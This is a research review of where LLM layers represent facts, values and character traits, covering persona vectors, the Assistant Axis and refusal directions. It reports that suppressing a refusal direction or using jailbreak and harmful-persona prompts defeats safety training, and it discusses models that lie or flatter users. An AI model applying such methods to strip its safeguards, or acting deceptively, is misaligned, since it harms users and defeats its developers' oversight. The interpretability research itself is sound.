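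A fall in entropy is poor evidence of abstraction, because one token with an oversized activation can cause it while the tokens that carry the content stay as varied as before. Removing that activation and checking whether the middle-layer embeddings get worse would be more informative.

Architecture matters too. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that changing how a transformer normalises its activations can suppress oversized activations while leaving attention sinks in place. Rizwan and colleagues also tested an embedding model built from Gemma 3 in which every token can attend to every other. Its entropy stayed roughly constant with depth, but its semantic performance still dipped at mid-depth, so compression can't fully explain the dip.

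The pretraining data may also affect which layers are most informative. In *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations*, Batra, Gumber and colleagues (2026) fitted a regression from each layer of a model to a task's labels and selected the three or four layers that were most informative together. For identifying cars, they selected layers 4, 5 and 6 (numbered from 0 to 11) of CLIP, which learned from 400 million varied pairs of images and captions, and layers 9, 10 and 11 of MAE, which learned only from the narrower ImageNet collection. They suggest that diverse data spreads useful information across more layers.

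But CLIP and MAE also have different objectives, and DINOv2 doesn't fit the explanation well, because its last layer was the first choice even though it was trained on 142 million images. The objective alone doesn't explain which layers were selected either. BERT and ModernBERT were both trained to fill in masked words, but the selected layers were mostly late in BERT and mostly early in ModernBERT. Separating the effects of data and objective would require models that share an architecture and differ only in their data or only in their objective.

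### What happens without the middle layers

The second premise is that the model uses what its middle layers contain. One test is to skip a layer, so that the residual stream passes it unchanged. In *Persistent Depth Ordering amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining*, Tao, Cheng and Xie (2026) skipped each layer except the first and last, one at a time, and counted how often the most likely next token changed. On general text, it changed at an average of 13% of positions in the fully trained OLMo-2 7B and 37% in Pythia 160M, which has only 12 layers.

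The same experiment on earlier checkpoints shows that the layers that mattered most early in pretraining tended to matter most at the end. Across 11 combinations of model and text type, the median rank correlation between the first and last checkpoints was 0.675. The sizes of the effects changed more than their ranking, and a fifth of the layers typically accounted for about two-thirds of the total change. In nine of the 11 combinations, the largest share of that change was in the first third of the tested layers. Entropy in Pythia changes most in the middle layers, so entropy and importance need not change most in the same layers.

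Tao and colleagues also asked why skipping a layer did more damage to Pythia 160M as training went on. They found that layers contributed more to the residual stream, with the average size of a layer's contribution, relative to the stream, growing from 0.39 to 0.59. Disturbances of the same relative size came to affect the output slightly less, so the later layers had not become more sensitive to them.

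A group of layers can matter even when removing any one of them has little effect. *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (2026) reports that removing neighbouring layers together did more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each one separately. One possible reason is that nearby layers compute similar things, so one may compensate when another is removed. Pairs of layers with more similar activations showed more of this extra damage in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 1.7B, but the relation was weak in Qwen3 14B and absent in Gemma 3 4B.

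The damage from removing layers also depends on what researchers measure. One pruning method chose which quarter of Llama's layers to remove by trying to preserve the model's predictions on Wikipedia text. It removed middle layers, and the model's accuracy was 54.4% on WinoGrande, a test of which of two nouns a pronoun refers to, where guessing gives 50%. Two other methods removed deep layers instead and kept accuracy at 71.1% and 69.7%.

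*Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) describes the same trade-off in a 32-layer model. Removing layers from 7–14 preserved general language modelling better, while removing layers from 21–29 preserved task-specific features better. The best eight layers to remove for general language modelling were a mixture of middle and deep layers. Some tasks rely on the middle layers more than fluent text does, which supports the second premise for those tasks. Removing a layer takes out everything it does, so a removal experiment can't show which information those tasks rely on.

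### Running layers twice or out of order

If the middle layers carry out a step of reasoning, running them again might improve the answer. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer model. It repeated or skipped every possible run of consecutive layers and measured accuracy on part of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. Repeating layers 18–22 gave the largest improvement. Repeating or skipping a block that straddled layer 6 made accuracy collapse, while skipping a block after layer 25 did little harm.

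The predicted token distributions also change character at layers 6 and 25, while neighbouring layers between those two give similar distributions. A middle block can run twice, probably because its output is in a form that it can also take as input, whereas a block that spans layer 6 converts one form into another. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) found that repeating four middle layers without further training gave a similar benefit on simple reasoning tasks, though the benefit was small on some of them.

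Westerhoff and colleagues then looked for stronger effects by searching, in six models, for a sequence of skipped and repeated layers that led to the right answer to each question. They often found one, but undoing a single change usually made the answer wrong again, and on MMLU-Pro the sequences had adapted to the right answer's position in the list rather than its content. They also trained a small network to choose a sequence for each new question, but its first choice was always the normal order. A similar network had improved scores in the earlier system they were reproducing, but they traced the improvement to better-formatted answers. A corrected answer is therefore weak evidence that the extra pass through the layers added any reasoning.

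How well a model tolerates having its layers reordered depends on its architecture and training. Some models, called "looped" models, run one block of layers several times in every pass. *From Growing to Looping* found that swapping pairs of adjacent layers harmed a fully looped model more than an ordinary one. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) studied models that gain layers during training. At 360 million parameters, these models could hardly predict the last word of a passage from any layer before the very end, whereas an ordinary model reached its best performance at an earlier layer. The depth at which a capability appears therefore depends partly on the training procedure.

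### Whether middle layers store facts

The most influential claim about storage concerns facts and comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). Meng, Bau and colleagues used a form of activation patching called causal tracing. They gave a model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is located in the city of" and added noise to the subject's tokens so that the model no longer favoured "Seattle". Then they restored activations from the run without noise, a few at a time. Restoring the output of middle-layer feed-forward blocks at the subject's last token had an especially large effect on the probability of "Seattle".

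"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" proposed that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers look up facts about the subject of a sentence. If so, changing the weights of one block should change the fact the model recalls. The paper's editing method, ROME, made a rank-one change to one feed-forward matrix and could make the model give a new answer, even when the question was reworded.

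In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether edits work best at the layers where causal tracing finds the largest effect, as they should if tracing finds where a fact is stored. They found almost no relation. Edits could succeed at layers where tracing had found little effect, and the choice of layer predicted success far better than the tracing result did.

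This is less surprising because all layers write to the same residual stream, so an edit at one layer can override what another layer supplies. A successful edit, like successful steering, shows that the layer can control the answer, but not that it held the answer before the edit.

Recent results also cast doubt on whether an edit changes only one fact. Rizwan and colleagues tested AlphaEdit, a newer method designed to leave other knowledge intact, with prompts about facts unrelated to the edit. The most likely next token changed in 57% of cases when the prompt shared the wording of the edited one, and in 49% when the wording was different. These results are consistent with many associations sharing the same weights and the input's wording helping to select among them. They don't support treating a middle layer as a list of separate facts that a developer can rewrite one by one.

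### When capabilities form during pretraining

Training checkpoints can show whether the middle layers become more abstract as the model becomes more capable. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) trained crosscoders on the middle layer of three models with about a billion parameters each, using several checkpoints at once. They estimated how much each feature contributed to subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after "the keys". Pythia 1B's accuracy rose from near chance to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training.

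After 1 billion training tokens, many of the important features responded to particular tokens or word fragments, such as "-ans" in "vans". Features that appeared later in training responded to broader classes, such as plural nouns for people. The features kept changing long after accuracy had levelled off, and by 286 billion tokens new ones had appeared for nouns formed from verbs. In the multilingual model BLOOM, several features specific to one language gave way to features shared across languages, mostly languages written in the Latin script.

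This is good evidence that a middle layer acquires abstract features and that the model uses them, although the estimates of each feature's contribution rely on gradients. Because the researchers studied only the middle layer, they can't say whether the same features formed earlier or more strongly in other layers.

The order in which models acquire skills seems to depend less on the training data than one might expect. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters on 91 simple tasks during pretraining and recorded when each model first passed a fixed accuracy on each task. Models learned copying first, then simple string operations such as changing case, then word forms, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge, and finally harder combinations. The rank correlation between two models' orders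 averaged 0.81. It was 0.87 for Amber and Crystal, two 7-billion-parameter models, although one was trained mainly on natural language and the other on a mixture with much more code.

A task that combines two skills emerged no earlier than either of its parts in 54 of 76 cases. Agreement between models fell substantially when Liu and colleagues replaced the fixed accuracy threshold with a fraction of each model's best score.

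They also averaged activations on correctly solved examples to get one vector per task. Tasks with similar vectors improved at similar times, and this relationship predicted most of the variation in the learning curve of a held-out combined task. The vectors came from whichever extraction method worked best for each model, so the result links capabilities to internal representations but doesn't locate them at a particular depth.

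A model's answers can also be misleading about when a capability arises, because they depend partly on the matrix that turns the last activation into token scores. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that by step 512 of Pythia 6.9B's 143,000 training steps, a probe could tell almost perfectly from the last activation whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, but the model's own choice of verb was still at chance. In small models they trained themselves, raising the learning rate for the output matrix alone closed this kind of gap sooner and barely changed the final loss.

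In Pythia, the output matrix reorganises most between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training, a span of only a few billion tokens. Liu and colleagues' checkpoints are much further apart than that, so the delay is unlikely to explain the order they found. But because of the delay, a sudden early improvement in a model's answers may not reflect anything new in its middle layers.

### Which sense of "arise" survives

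In one experiment, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues compared what linear probes could read from a model's layers with the model's own answers to the same school science questions. The probes did best between 25% and 75% of the depth. Answers read through the logit lens barely improved until 40–60% of the depth, then improved sharply and kept improving into the last layers. The logit lens can misread middle layers, which may exaggerate the delay. Still, for this kind of task, a capability can become readable in the middle layers before the model's output reflects it. By contrast, a token's identity is easiest to read in the first layers, and in the paraphrase test meaning became clearest in later ones.

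The claim that middle layers compute something necessary has better support, because it rests on experiments that alter the network. Removing middle layers can bring pronoun resolution close to chance, and repeating some of them can raise exam scores. The claim holds for groups of layers working with the rest of the network, because middle layers need input in the form that the early layers produce, and the last layers must convert the result into a token. These experiments don't show that capabilities form only in the middle layers.

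The claim that middle layers store facts, values or character traits has the weakest support. Causal tracing shows that feed-forward outputs in the middle layers matter for recalling a fact, but neither tracing nor successful editing shows that those layers alone hold it. Similarly, a direction for a value or trait may be readable in the middle layers, and even steer behaviour, without the value or trait being stored there. A developer who wants to change what a model knows or does therefore can't assume that the layer where a concept is easiest to read is the right one to train.

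## Whether values and character are represented in middle layers

A language model might explain well why honesty matters and then lie to the user. Whether that model "has" the value of honesty depends on which of four things "has" means.

- The model has a concept of honesty if it can define honesty, tell it apart from tact, and recognise it in a story.
- It makes a judgement about honesty if it works out that the concept applies to the case at hand, for example that the answer it is about to give is a lie.
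- It has a disposition towards honesty if it tends to tell the truth.
- It gives honesty a stable priority if it keeps telling the truth when a lie would please the user or finish the task, across topics and in long conversations.

A model that praises honesty but lies has the concept of honesty without the disposition to be honest. It may also make the right judgement, if it represents its own answer as false. Another model might have the disposition and tell the truth by default, but lie whenever it is instructed to because it doesn't give honesty priority over instructions.

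Each of these meanings needs its own kind of experiment. A probe that detects honesty in a middle layer is evidence for the concept, or for the judgement if researchers trained the probe on the model's own true and false answers. Evidence for a disposition has to come from the model's behaviour, and evidence for a priority has to come from cases where honesty conflicts with something else.

### How a persona vector is extracted

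A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced a method for finding these vectors in *Persona Vectors* (2025), and much later work on character uses a version of it. For honesty, the method would work as follows.

1. Researchers write five pairs of system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before a conversation. One prompt in each pair tells the model to be honest and the other tells it to deceive. They then ask 20 questions under every prompt. With one answer to each, that gives the 200 samples that Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, report for the original study.
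2. A second model scores every answer from 0 to 100 for honesty, and the researchers discard the failures. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), which applies the method to altruism, keeps a pair of answers only if the positive one scores at least 50 and the negative one scores less.
3. At a given layer, they average the activations over all the tokens of each remaining answer.
4. They average the honest answers, average the deceptive ones, and subtract:

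$$v_\ell = \bar{h}^{+}_\ell - \bar{h}^{-}_\ell$$

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and three questions give three pairs of answers.

- The first honest answer has two tokens, with activations (2, 0) and (4, 2), so its mean is (3, 1). The other honest answers have means of (5, 3) and (1, 4).
- The deceptive answers have means of (1, 0), (1, 2) and (1, 1).
- The judge gives the third honest answer only 30 for honesty, so the third pair drops out.
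- The honest mean is now (4, 2) and the deceptive mean is (1, 1), so the persona vector is (3, 1).
- Adding half of this vector to an activation of (1, 1) gives (2.5, 1.5), which should make the answer more honest.

Keeping the failed pair would have given (2, 1.67), which is 21 degrees from (3, 1). The filter matters most when a model often fails to play the part.

The second number in (3, 1) may have nothing to do with honesty. If honest answers hedge more and that number measures hedging, steering with the vector will add hedging too. The contrast also comes from a model following instructions, so it separates two roles the model can play but doesn't show which one it would play without instructions.

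The difference of means also gives a single direction even when several matter. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) prove this for a simple model of superposition in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*. If $r$ independent directions distinguish two sets of texts, the method recovers only one of the $r$ dimensions they span, however many examples there are. Honest and deceptive answers might differ along both axes of the example for unrelated reasons, and the method would still return only the vector (3, 1).

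### Character traits and the Assistant Axis

Chen and colleagues studied traits including evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making things up). They tested for causation by steering the models, mainly to suppress a trait. They tried every fourth layer and chose the most effective one. In Qwen2.5-7B, this was layer 20 of 28 (71% of the depth) for most traits and layer 16 (57%) for hallucination. In Llama 3.1 8B, it was layer 16 of 32 (50%).

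Izawa and colleagues found that steering Qwen2.5-7B more strongly with persona vectors raised its trait scores but made its text less coherent. They added the vectors to the residual stream and recorded the trait scores they could reach while keeping a separate coherence score at 80 out of 100 or higher. These trait scores averaged 14 for evil, 23 for sycophancy and 18 for humour.

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, extended the method to 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. At full strength, scores for general character traits rose by an average of 21 points in Qwen3-8B and 11 in gpt-oss-20b. They did not compare these gains with the effect of random vectors of the same length, so part of a gain could come from disturbing the model in any direction. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through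 LLM Pretraining*, did run random controls on Olmo 3 7B. They found that persona vectors form early in pretraining and still steer the finished model.

Chat models also have a default character, the helpful assistant. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction that measures how closely a model keeps to this character. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and collected 1,200 answers for each. They then averaged the middle-layer activations for each role. The main direction of variation ran from fantastical and theatrical roles to ones such as reviewer and analyst, and the roles' positions along it were similar across the models (correlations above 0.92). The default assistant was 3% of the range away from one end of this direction, but well inside the range on the other leading directions.

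The Assistant Axis is the mean activation of the default assistant minus the mean of the role vectors. To test it, Lu and colleagues used prompts that ask for a harmful persona, which drew harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time. Steering towards the assistant end reduced that rate significantly. They then tried a gentler intervention, activation capping, which changes an activation $h$ only when its component along the axis $v$ falls below a floor $\tau$:

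$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

If $v$ is (1, 0) and the floor is 2, an activation of (0.5, 3) becomes (2, 3), while (4, 3) stays the same. In Qwen and Llama, capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability. The axis is clearly visible at the middle layer, but capping worked best later, on layers 46–53 of 64 in Qwen and 56–71 of 80 in Llama, or 70% to 89% of the depth. Lu and colleagues also had to cap several layers at once.

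The axis is good evidence that models represent their default character and that this representation affects behavior, but it is weaker evidence about any particular value. In one test, a role's position on the axis correlated only moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with how often the model answered a harmful question in that role. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, but the model gave more harmful answers as the demon.

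### Moral foundations and human values

In psychology, moral foundations theory sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) built a direction for each foundation from about 200 one-sentence scenarios. They did this in seven base models and their seven chat versions, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They then tested the directions on ordinary writing, using Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation.

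In the base models, each moral foundation's direction separated moral content from a baseline of social norms by 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations at the best layer. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen moral text scores higher than a baseline text about 55% of the time at the low end of that range and 69% at the high end, compared with 50% by chance. The models seem to represent these concepts, but a single direction captures them only roughly.

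To test for a causal effect, Yu and colleagues steered the models' answers to a moral questionnaire with five-point ratings. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and moral foundation, the ratings rose almost in proportion to the steering strength, where a strength of 1 means a vector as long as the average activation. The slope was 1.42 points per unit of strength in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B and 2.62 in the chat version of Mistral 7B. The models kept their general abilities up to a strength of 0.2, where these slopes give modest shifts of about 0.28 and 0.52 points.

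A questionnaire measures what a model endorses when asked, so a model that praises honesty but tells lies would do well on it. Yu and colleagues themselves cite earlier evidence of "moral hypocrisy" in language models, meaning gaps between the principles the models endorse and their judgements of concrete cases.

Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) come closer to studying conduct in *BACH-V*. They tested ten values, including integrity, the nearest to honesty, in six models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. They trained probes on abstract passages about each value. The probes also responded to the right value in stories that never named it, such as one about children deciphering a hidden diary (curiosity), and in written reasoning about decisions. The best probes were at 39% to 69% of the depth in five of the models, but at layer 8 of 42 (19%) in Gemma 2 9B. For integrity, they steered Qwen3-8B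 at layer 25 of 36 and Llama 3 8B at layer 15 of 32.

Steering along a probe's direction changed whether a model judged a story relevant to the value, and which of two actions it chose. *BACH-V* presents these shifts as distributions and gives no single effect size. Steering did not change judgements about the abstract passages. For equality in Qwen3-8B, the average probability of "relevant" stayed near 50% at every steering strength.

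Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values act as stable anchors. But their test was less sensitive for the abstract passages than for the stories and choices. They left out stories and choices on which the model was already nearly certain, but the model was nearly certain, one way or the other, on most of the abstract passages. A push that raises a probability from 50% to 73% raises one of 99% only to 99.6%. The abstract concept may therefore be just as easy to steer.

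These experiments are evidence that middle layers represent the concept and the judgement, and they show that steering along a value's direction can influence a choice. If the same holds for honesty, steering could make a deceptive model choose the honest option more often. That wouldn't show that the model was disposed to be honest before the steering, and choosing an option in a story is also quite different from telling a user the truth.

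### Refusal and harmfulness

Refusing harmful requests is a disposition that developers deliberately train into chat models. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that, in each model studied, one direction was necessary and sufficient for refusal. Suppressing that direction made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones.

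Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that the refusal direction is distinct from the direction that represents a model's judgement that a request is harmful. They followed a harmless request with a question about whether it could cause harm. Strengthening the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from no to yes. Strengthening the refusal direction generally left the answer at no, even though it makes models decline harmless requests.

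Harmfulness and refusal also appear at different points in the text. Activations at the last token of the request grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model then responded wrongly. Activations at the last token of the full prompt, which comes after some formatting tokens, grouped by whether the model would refuse.

A model can represent a request as harmful and still comply. Zhao and colleagues found this with some prompts designed to get around safety training. They also built a detector that reads the harmfulness representation. In Qwen2, it identified 75% of the harmful requests that relied on persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier.

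Later work also weakened the claim that refusal has only one direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three models, including refusals of unsafe requests and of questions too vague to answer. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Yet strengthening any of the directions increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests in much the same way. The main difference was how the model refused, for example by citing a policy or by asking for missing information.

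A single control can thus work on a behaviour whose representation has many parts. *Minionese* (2026) describes research that found cones of directions, each able to mediate refusal. Harm may also have several directions. The LessWrong post *harmfulness directions in olmo* reports that different kinds of harm have related directions that don't converge on one. Wang and colleagues' theorem implies that a single difference of means could not have revealed several directions. Joad and colleagues found them because they computed a separate difference for each kind of refusal.

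### Does the best steering layer hold the value?

Successful steering, like a successful edit of a fact, shows only that a layer can control an answer. If steering for honesty works best at layer 20, honesty does not necessarily reside there. Steering works well only if the later layers can use the added vector and enough of them remain to act on it. Its effect also depends on the vector's length relative to the activations, whose lengths differ with depth. A vector of length 5 is half as long as an activation of length 10, but a tenth as long as one of length 50.

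The search for a best layer can also make the evidence look more consistent than it is. *PERSONA* (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B towards ten personality traits at layers 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25. Layer 20 had the highest average score and was best for eight of the ten traits. Chen and colleagues had also chosen layer 20 in this model, but they tested only every fourth layer. Both searches included layer 20 and skipped the layers next to it, so the best layer could be one or two away. Moskvoretskii and colleagues took their layers from earlier findings, so their choice isn't independent support. Yu and colleagues selected each model's layer by how well it responded to steering and then reported the response at that layer, which favours clean results.

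The best reply to this objection is that Izawa and colleagues found similar layers without searching for the best steering effect. They computed the persona vector before and after every attention and feed-forward block and compared the directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, the direction changed gradually until the attention block of layer 20, changed sharply there, and then hardly changed up to the output. In Llama 3.1 8B, the sharp change occurred at layer 14. In each model, three attention heads in that block contributed most to all six traits they studied.

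They then prompted Qwen2.5-7B to express a trait while zeroing the outputs of these heads and of the strongest heads in layers 15 and 19. Trait scores fell sharply, while removing random heads had no such effect. The model's knowledge and coherence stayed largely intact. This is better evidence than steering because it shows the model normally relies on those heads when it follows an instruction to adopt a character.

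But the same three heads were involved in evil, humour and helplessness, so they seem to help the model take on characters in general rather than store any one value. Removing them may only have stopped the instruction from affecting the answer. In two larger models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 30B, such heads were spread over several layers.

Traits can also be steered or read at many depths. In the 53-trait study, the best layer was most often 20 in Qwen3-8B, followed by 25, and most often 15 in gpt-oss-20b. Yu and colleagues looked for SAE features that point the same way as their moral directions. The match was closest at layers 15–19 in Llama 3.1 8B, around the middle. It was close in early and late layers in Qwen2.5-7B, and closest in the last layers in Qwen3 30B.

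If a trait forms in one place, the residual stream carries it onward, so every later layer should show it. This reasonably explains the late layers, but not the early peak in Qwen2.5-7B or why the trait would form in the middle.

If the objection about style is right, the directions may not represent values at all. In Qwen3-8B, the five most steerable traits included exaggeration, rudeness and hallucination, while nine task-related traits, including acting ethically, gained less than 4 points on average. Even among writing styles, *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) found that steering worked best for those already common in model output, such as bullet points and a formal tone. *harmfulness directions in olmo* warns that a direction can reflect superficial wording and still score well on texts similar to those used to derive it.

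Length can mislead in the same way. Yu and colleagues describe their scenarios as comparable in length, but those about loyalty average 14.7 words and those about social norms average 11.9, with standard deviations below 2, so most of them could be sorted correctly by length alone. Length probably doesn't explain the main result, since loyalty had the largest difference in length but the weakest separation.

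The rest of the objection has good answers too. The nine task-related traits already scored at least 70 out of 100 before steering, so they had little room to rise. Subtracting their vectors would be a fairer test, but Zeng and colleagues did not do this systematically. Some effects are also hard to describe as style. The harmfulness direction changes a yes-or-no answer about harm, and the value directions in *BACH-V* change which action a model chooses. Izawa and colleagues found that steering towards harmful traits affected knowledge and instruction-following differently from steering towards playful ones, and concluded that harmful responses are "not just stylistic artifacts".

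For honesty, the comparison would need true and deceptive answers of the same length, tone and degree of hedging. If a direction in the model's activations still separated them, and steering along it changed whether the model's statements were true, the direction would be much harder to dismiss as style.

### Evidence for stable priorities

To test whether a model puts honesty above pleasing the user, researchers would have to bring the two into conflict many times and vary how much is lost by telling the truth. Steering one trait at a time can't do this. In the closest experiment, Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B with two vectors at once, for all 171 pairs of 19 general traits. Both traits were evident in 64 pairs, one dominated in 67, and both were weakened in 40. In all 40 of those pairs, neither trait was part of the model's default behaviour.

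Default traits therefore seem sturdier than traits that steering has to bring out. But adding two vectors at full strength mainly tests how they interfere with each other, not which of two values the model would act on without steering.

Long conversations are a better test of stability, and the default character proved fragile in them. Lu and colleagues had other models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed near the assistant end of the axis in conversations about coding or writing, but moved away from it when the user was in emotional distress or pressed them on the nature of AI. The latest user message alone predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. Most persona vector studies score single answers, so they would miss this kind of change.

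## How adding or removing pretraining data changes internal representations

Developers commonly filter toxic text out of pretraining data because they reasonably expect a model to imitate its training data. But a model trained on very few insults may have a vague concept of an insult, which would make steering and fine-tuning less effective at controlling insults. Filtering could remove a behaviour, the concept of that behaviour, or the knowledge needed to carry it out, and a model can lose one of these while keeping the others.

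Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue that some toxic text in pretraining can make the finished model less toxic. They propose that the toxic text gives the model a cleaner representation of toxicity, which later training can suppress. They tested the idea first in a tiny transformer and then in a language model with about a billion parameters.

### Entanglement in a toy transformer

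To measure how strongly superposition affects a single feature, Li and colleagues define its entanglement as the largest absolute overlap between its direction $v_i$, a vector of length 1, and the direction of any other feature:

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

A value of 0 means the direction is perpendicular to all the others. A value of 1 means some other feature lies on the same line, so steering one always moves the other. The measure uses the absolute value because opposite directions are as hard to change separately as identical ones.

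For $N$ features in $M$ dimensions, with $N > M$, a result called the Welch bound gives the least possible value for the most entangled feature:

$$\max_i \mathcal{E}_i \geq \sqrt{\frac{N-M}{(N-1)M}}$$

For 12 features in 4 dimensions, this is $\sqrt{8/44}$, or about 0.43.

A single feature's entanglement can fall below the bound if that of other features rises above it. Three directions in a plane, spaced 120 degrees apart, each have an entanglement of 0.5, which is the bound for that case. If the first points straight up and the other two lie 10 degrees above and below the horizontal, the first drops to 0.17 and the other two rise to 0.94. Filtering risks making toxicity one of the highly entangled directions because toxicity is rare in clean text.

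The toy transformer had four layers and a four-dimensional residual stream. Its training text came from three generators that used the same four symbols. Each generator produced four distinct sequences, giving 12 features in total. Li and colleagues varied how much text one generator contributed and trained ten models on each mixture. When that generator was rare, its features were more entangled than the rest. As its share grew, their entanglement fell towards the others' average of about 0.8.

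That average is far above 0.43, so even the common features were packed much less evenly than they could have been. The experiment is good evidence that rarity can worsen crowding in a very small network. It's hard to say how crowded a real language model is, because nobody has a reliable count of its features.

### Adding 4chan to clean data

For the main experiment, Li and colleagues pretrained versions of the 24-layer OLMo-1B on C4, a filtered collection of web pages. They kept the amount of C4 constant and added posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive content, in proportions from 0% to 25%. The mixtures ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, and they trained two models on each.

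They then trained a linear probe on every attention head to classify 8,960 statements from ToxiGen, a dataset about demographic groups, as toxic or not. Average accuracy was only slightly higher in the 25% model than in the clean one, by 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points (95% confidence interval). But the 25% model also had more heads with unusually high accuracy, which matters because their steering method changes only the 30 best heads out of 384.

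The next table compares the clean model with the 10% model, which responded best to steering. An automatic rater scored toxicity from 0 to 100. Real Toxicity Prompts is a set of unfinished sentences that tend to draw toxic continuations. The loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text.

| Steering | Clean: ToxiGen | Clean: Real Toxicity Prompts | Clean: loss | 10% 4chan: ToxiGen | 10% 4chan: Real Toxicity Prompts | 10% 4chan: loss |
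|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Before any steering, the model trained with 4chan text was more toxic than the clean one, by 8 points on ToxiGen and 15 on Real Toxicity Prompts. A base model released without steering would keep all of this added toxicity. With weak steering, the 4chan model becomes the less toxic of the two. Its toxicity on ToxiGen falls by 33 points, compared with only 5 for the clean model, while the loss rises by 0.03 in both.

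The advantage is less clear at higher steering strengths. On Real Toxicity Prompts, the 4chan model with medium steering and the clean model with strong steering score almost the same (14.3 and 13.3), with almost the same loss. The 4chan model still does much better on ToxiGen, perhaps partly because the probes were also trained on ToxiGen.

Other methods also worked better after toxic pretraining. After DPO, the clean model scored 29.7 on Real Toxicity Prompts and the 10% model scored 13.0. After supervised fine-tuning, the scores were much closer, at 28.0 and 25.8. Above 10%, more 4chan text made the steered models more toxic again, though still less toxic than the steered clean model.

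Li and colleagues conclude that toxicity is less entangled in the models trained on 4chan data. However, they measured entanglement only in the toy transformer, and probe accuracy doesn't measure it, because a probe can succeed along a direction that overlaps heavily with others. The losses in the table are also inconclusive. Strong steering raised the loss by 0.61 in the 4chan model and 0.28 in the clean one. Lower entanglement would suggest the opposite, but the same nominal strength may move activations further in one model than in the other.

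The 4chan models were also trained on more text in total, which confounds the probing comparison because it has no control model trained on the same amount of extra harmless text. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) includes a control of this kind for filtering. Removing the toxic sentences from a small corpus, about 3% of the total, significantly reduced the model's measured bias and slightly harmed its performance. Removing as many non-toxic sentences harmed performance equally but reduced bias less. This fits the finding that toxic text makes a base model worse, but it doesn't test how easily later training can correct the model.

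### How often a fact must appear

Better evidence that frequency affects a representation comes from facts. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied relations such as a country and its largest city. For each relation they fitted a linear map from the subject's activation $s$ in a middle layer to the final activation $o$ from which the model reads off the answer:

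$$o \approx Ws + b$$

They tested each map by using it to edit the subject's activation so that the model would give a different subject's answer. The success rate of these edits correlated strongly (0.82) with how often the relation's subjects and objects had appeared together in the training text, and less with the frequency of the subjects alone (0.66) or the objects alone (0.59).

On average, edits succeeded more than 90% of the time once a relation's pairs had appeared together in the pretraining data about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, this threshold was the same early and late in pretraining. Some relations had a good linear map even when their pairs appeared together far less often than the threshold.

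Filtering out most mentions of a fact might therefore prevent a model from forming a clean linear representation of it, even if a few mentions remain. However, Merullo and colleagues did not filter any data, and frequent facts may differ from rare ones in ways other than frequency.

### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

Li and colleagues want the model to have a sharp concept of toxicity, but a developer may prefer a model to have no knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed every document with at least two blocklisted terms, which was about 8% of the pretraining documents and 9% of the midtraining documents.

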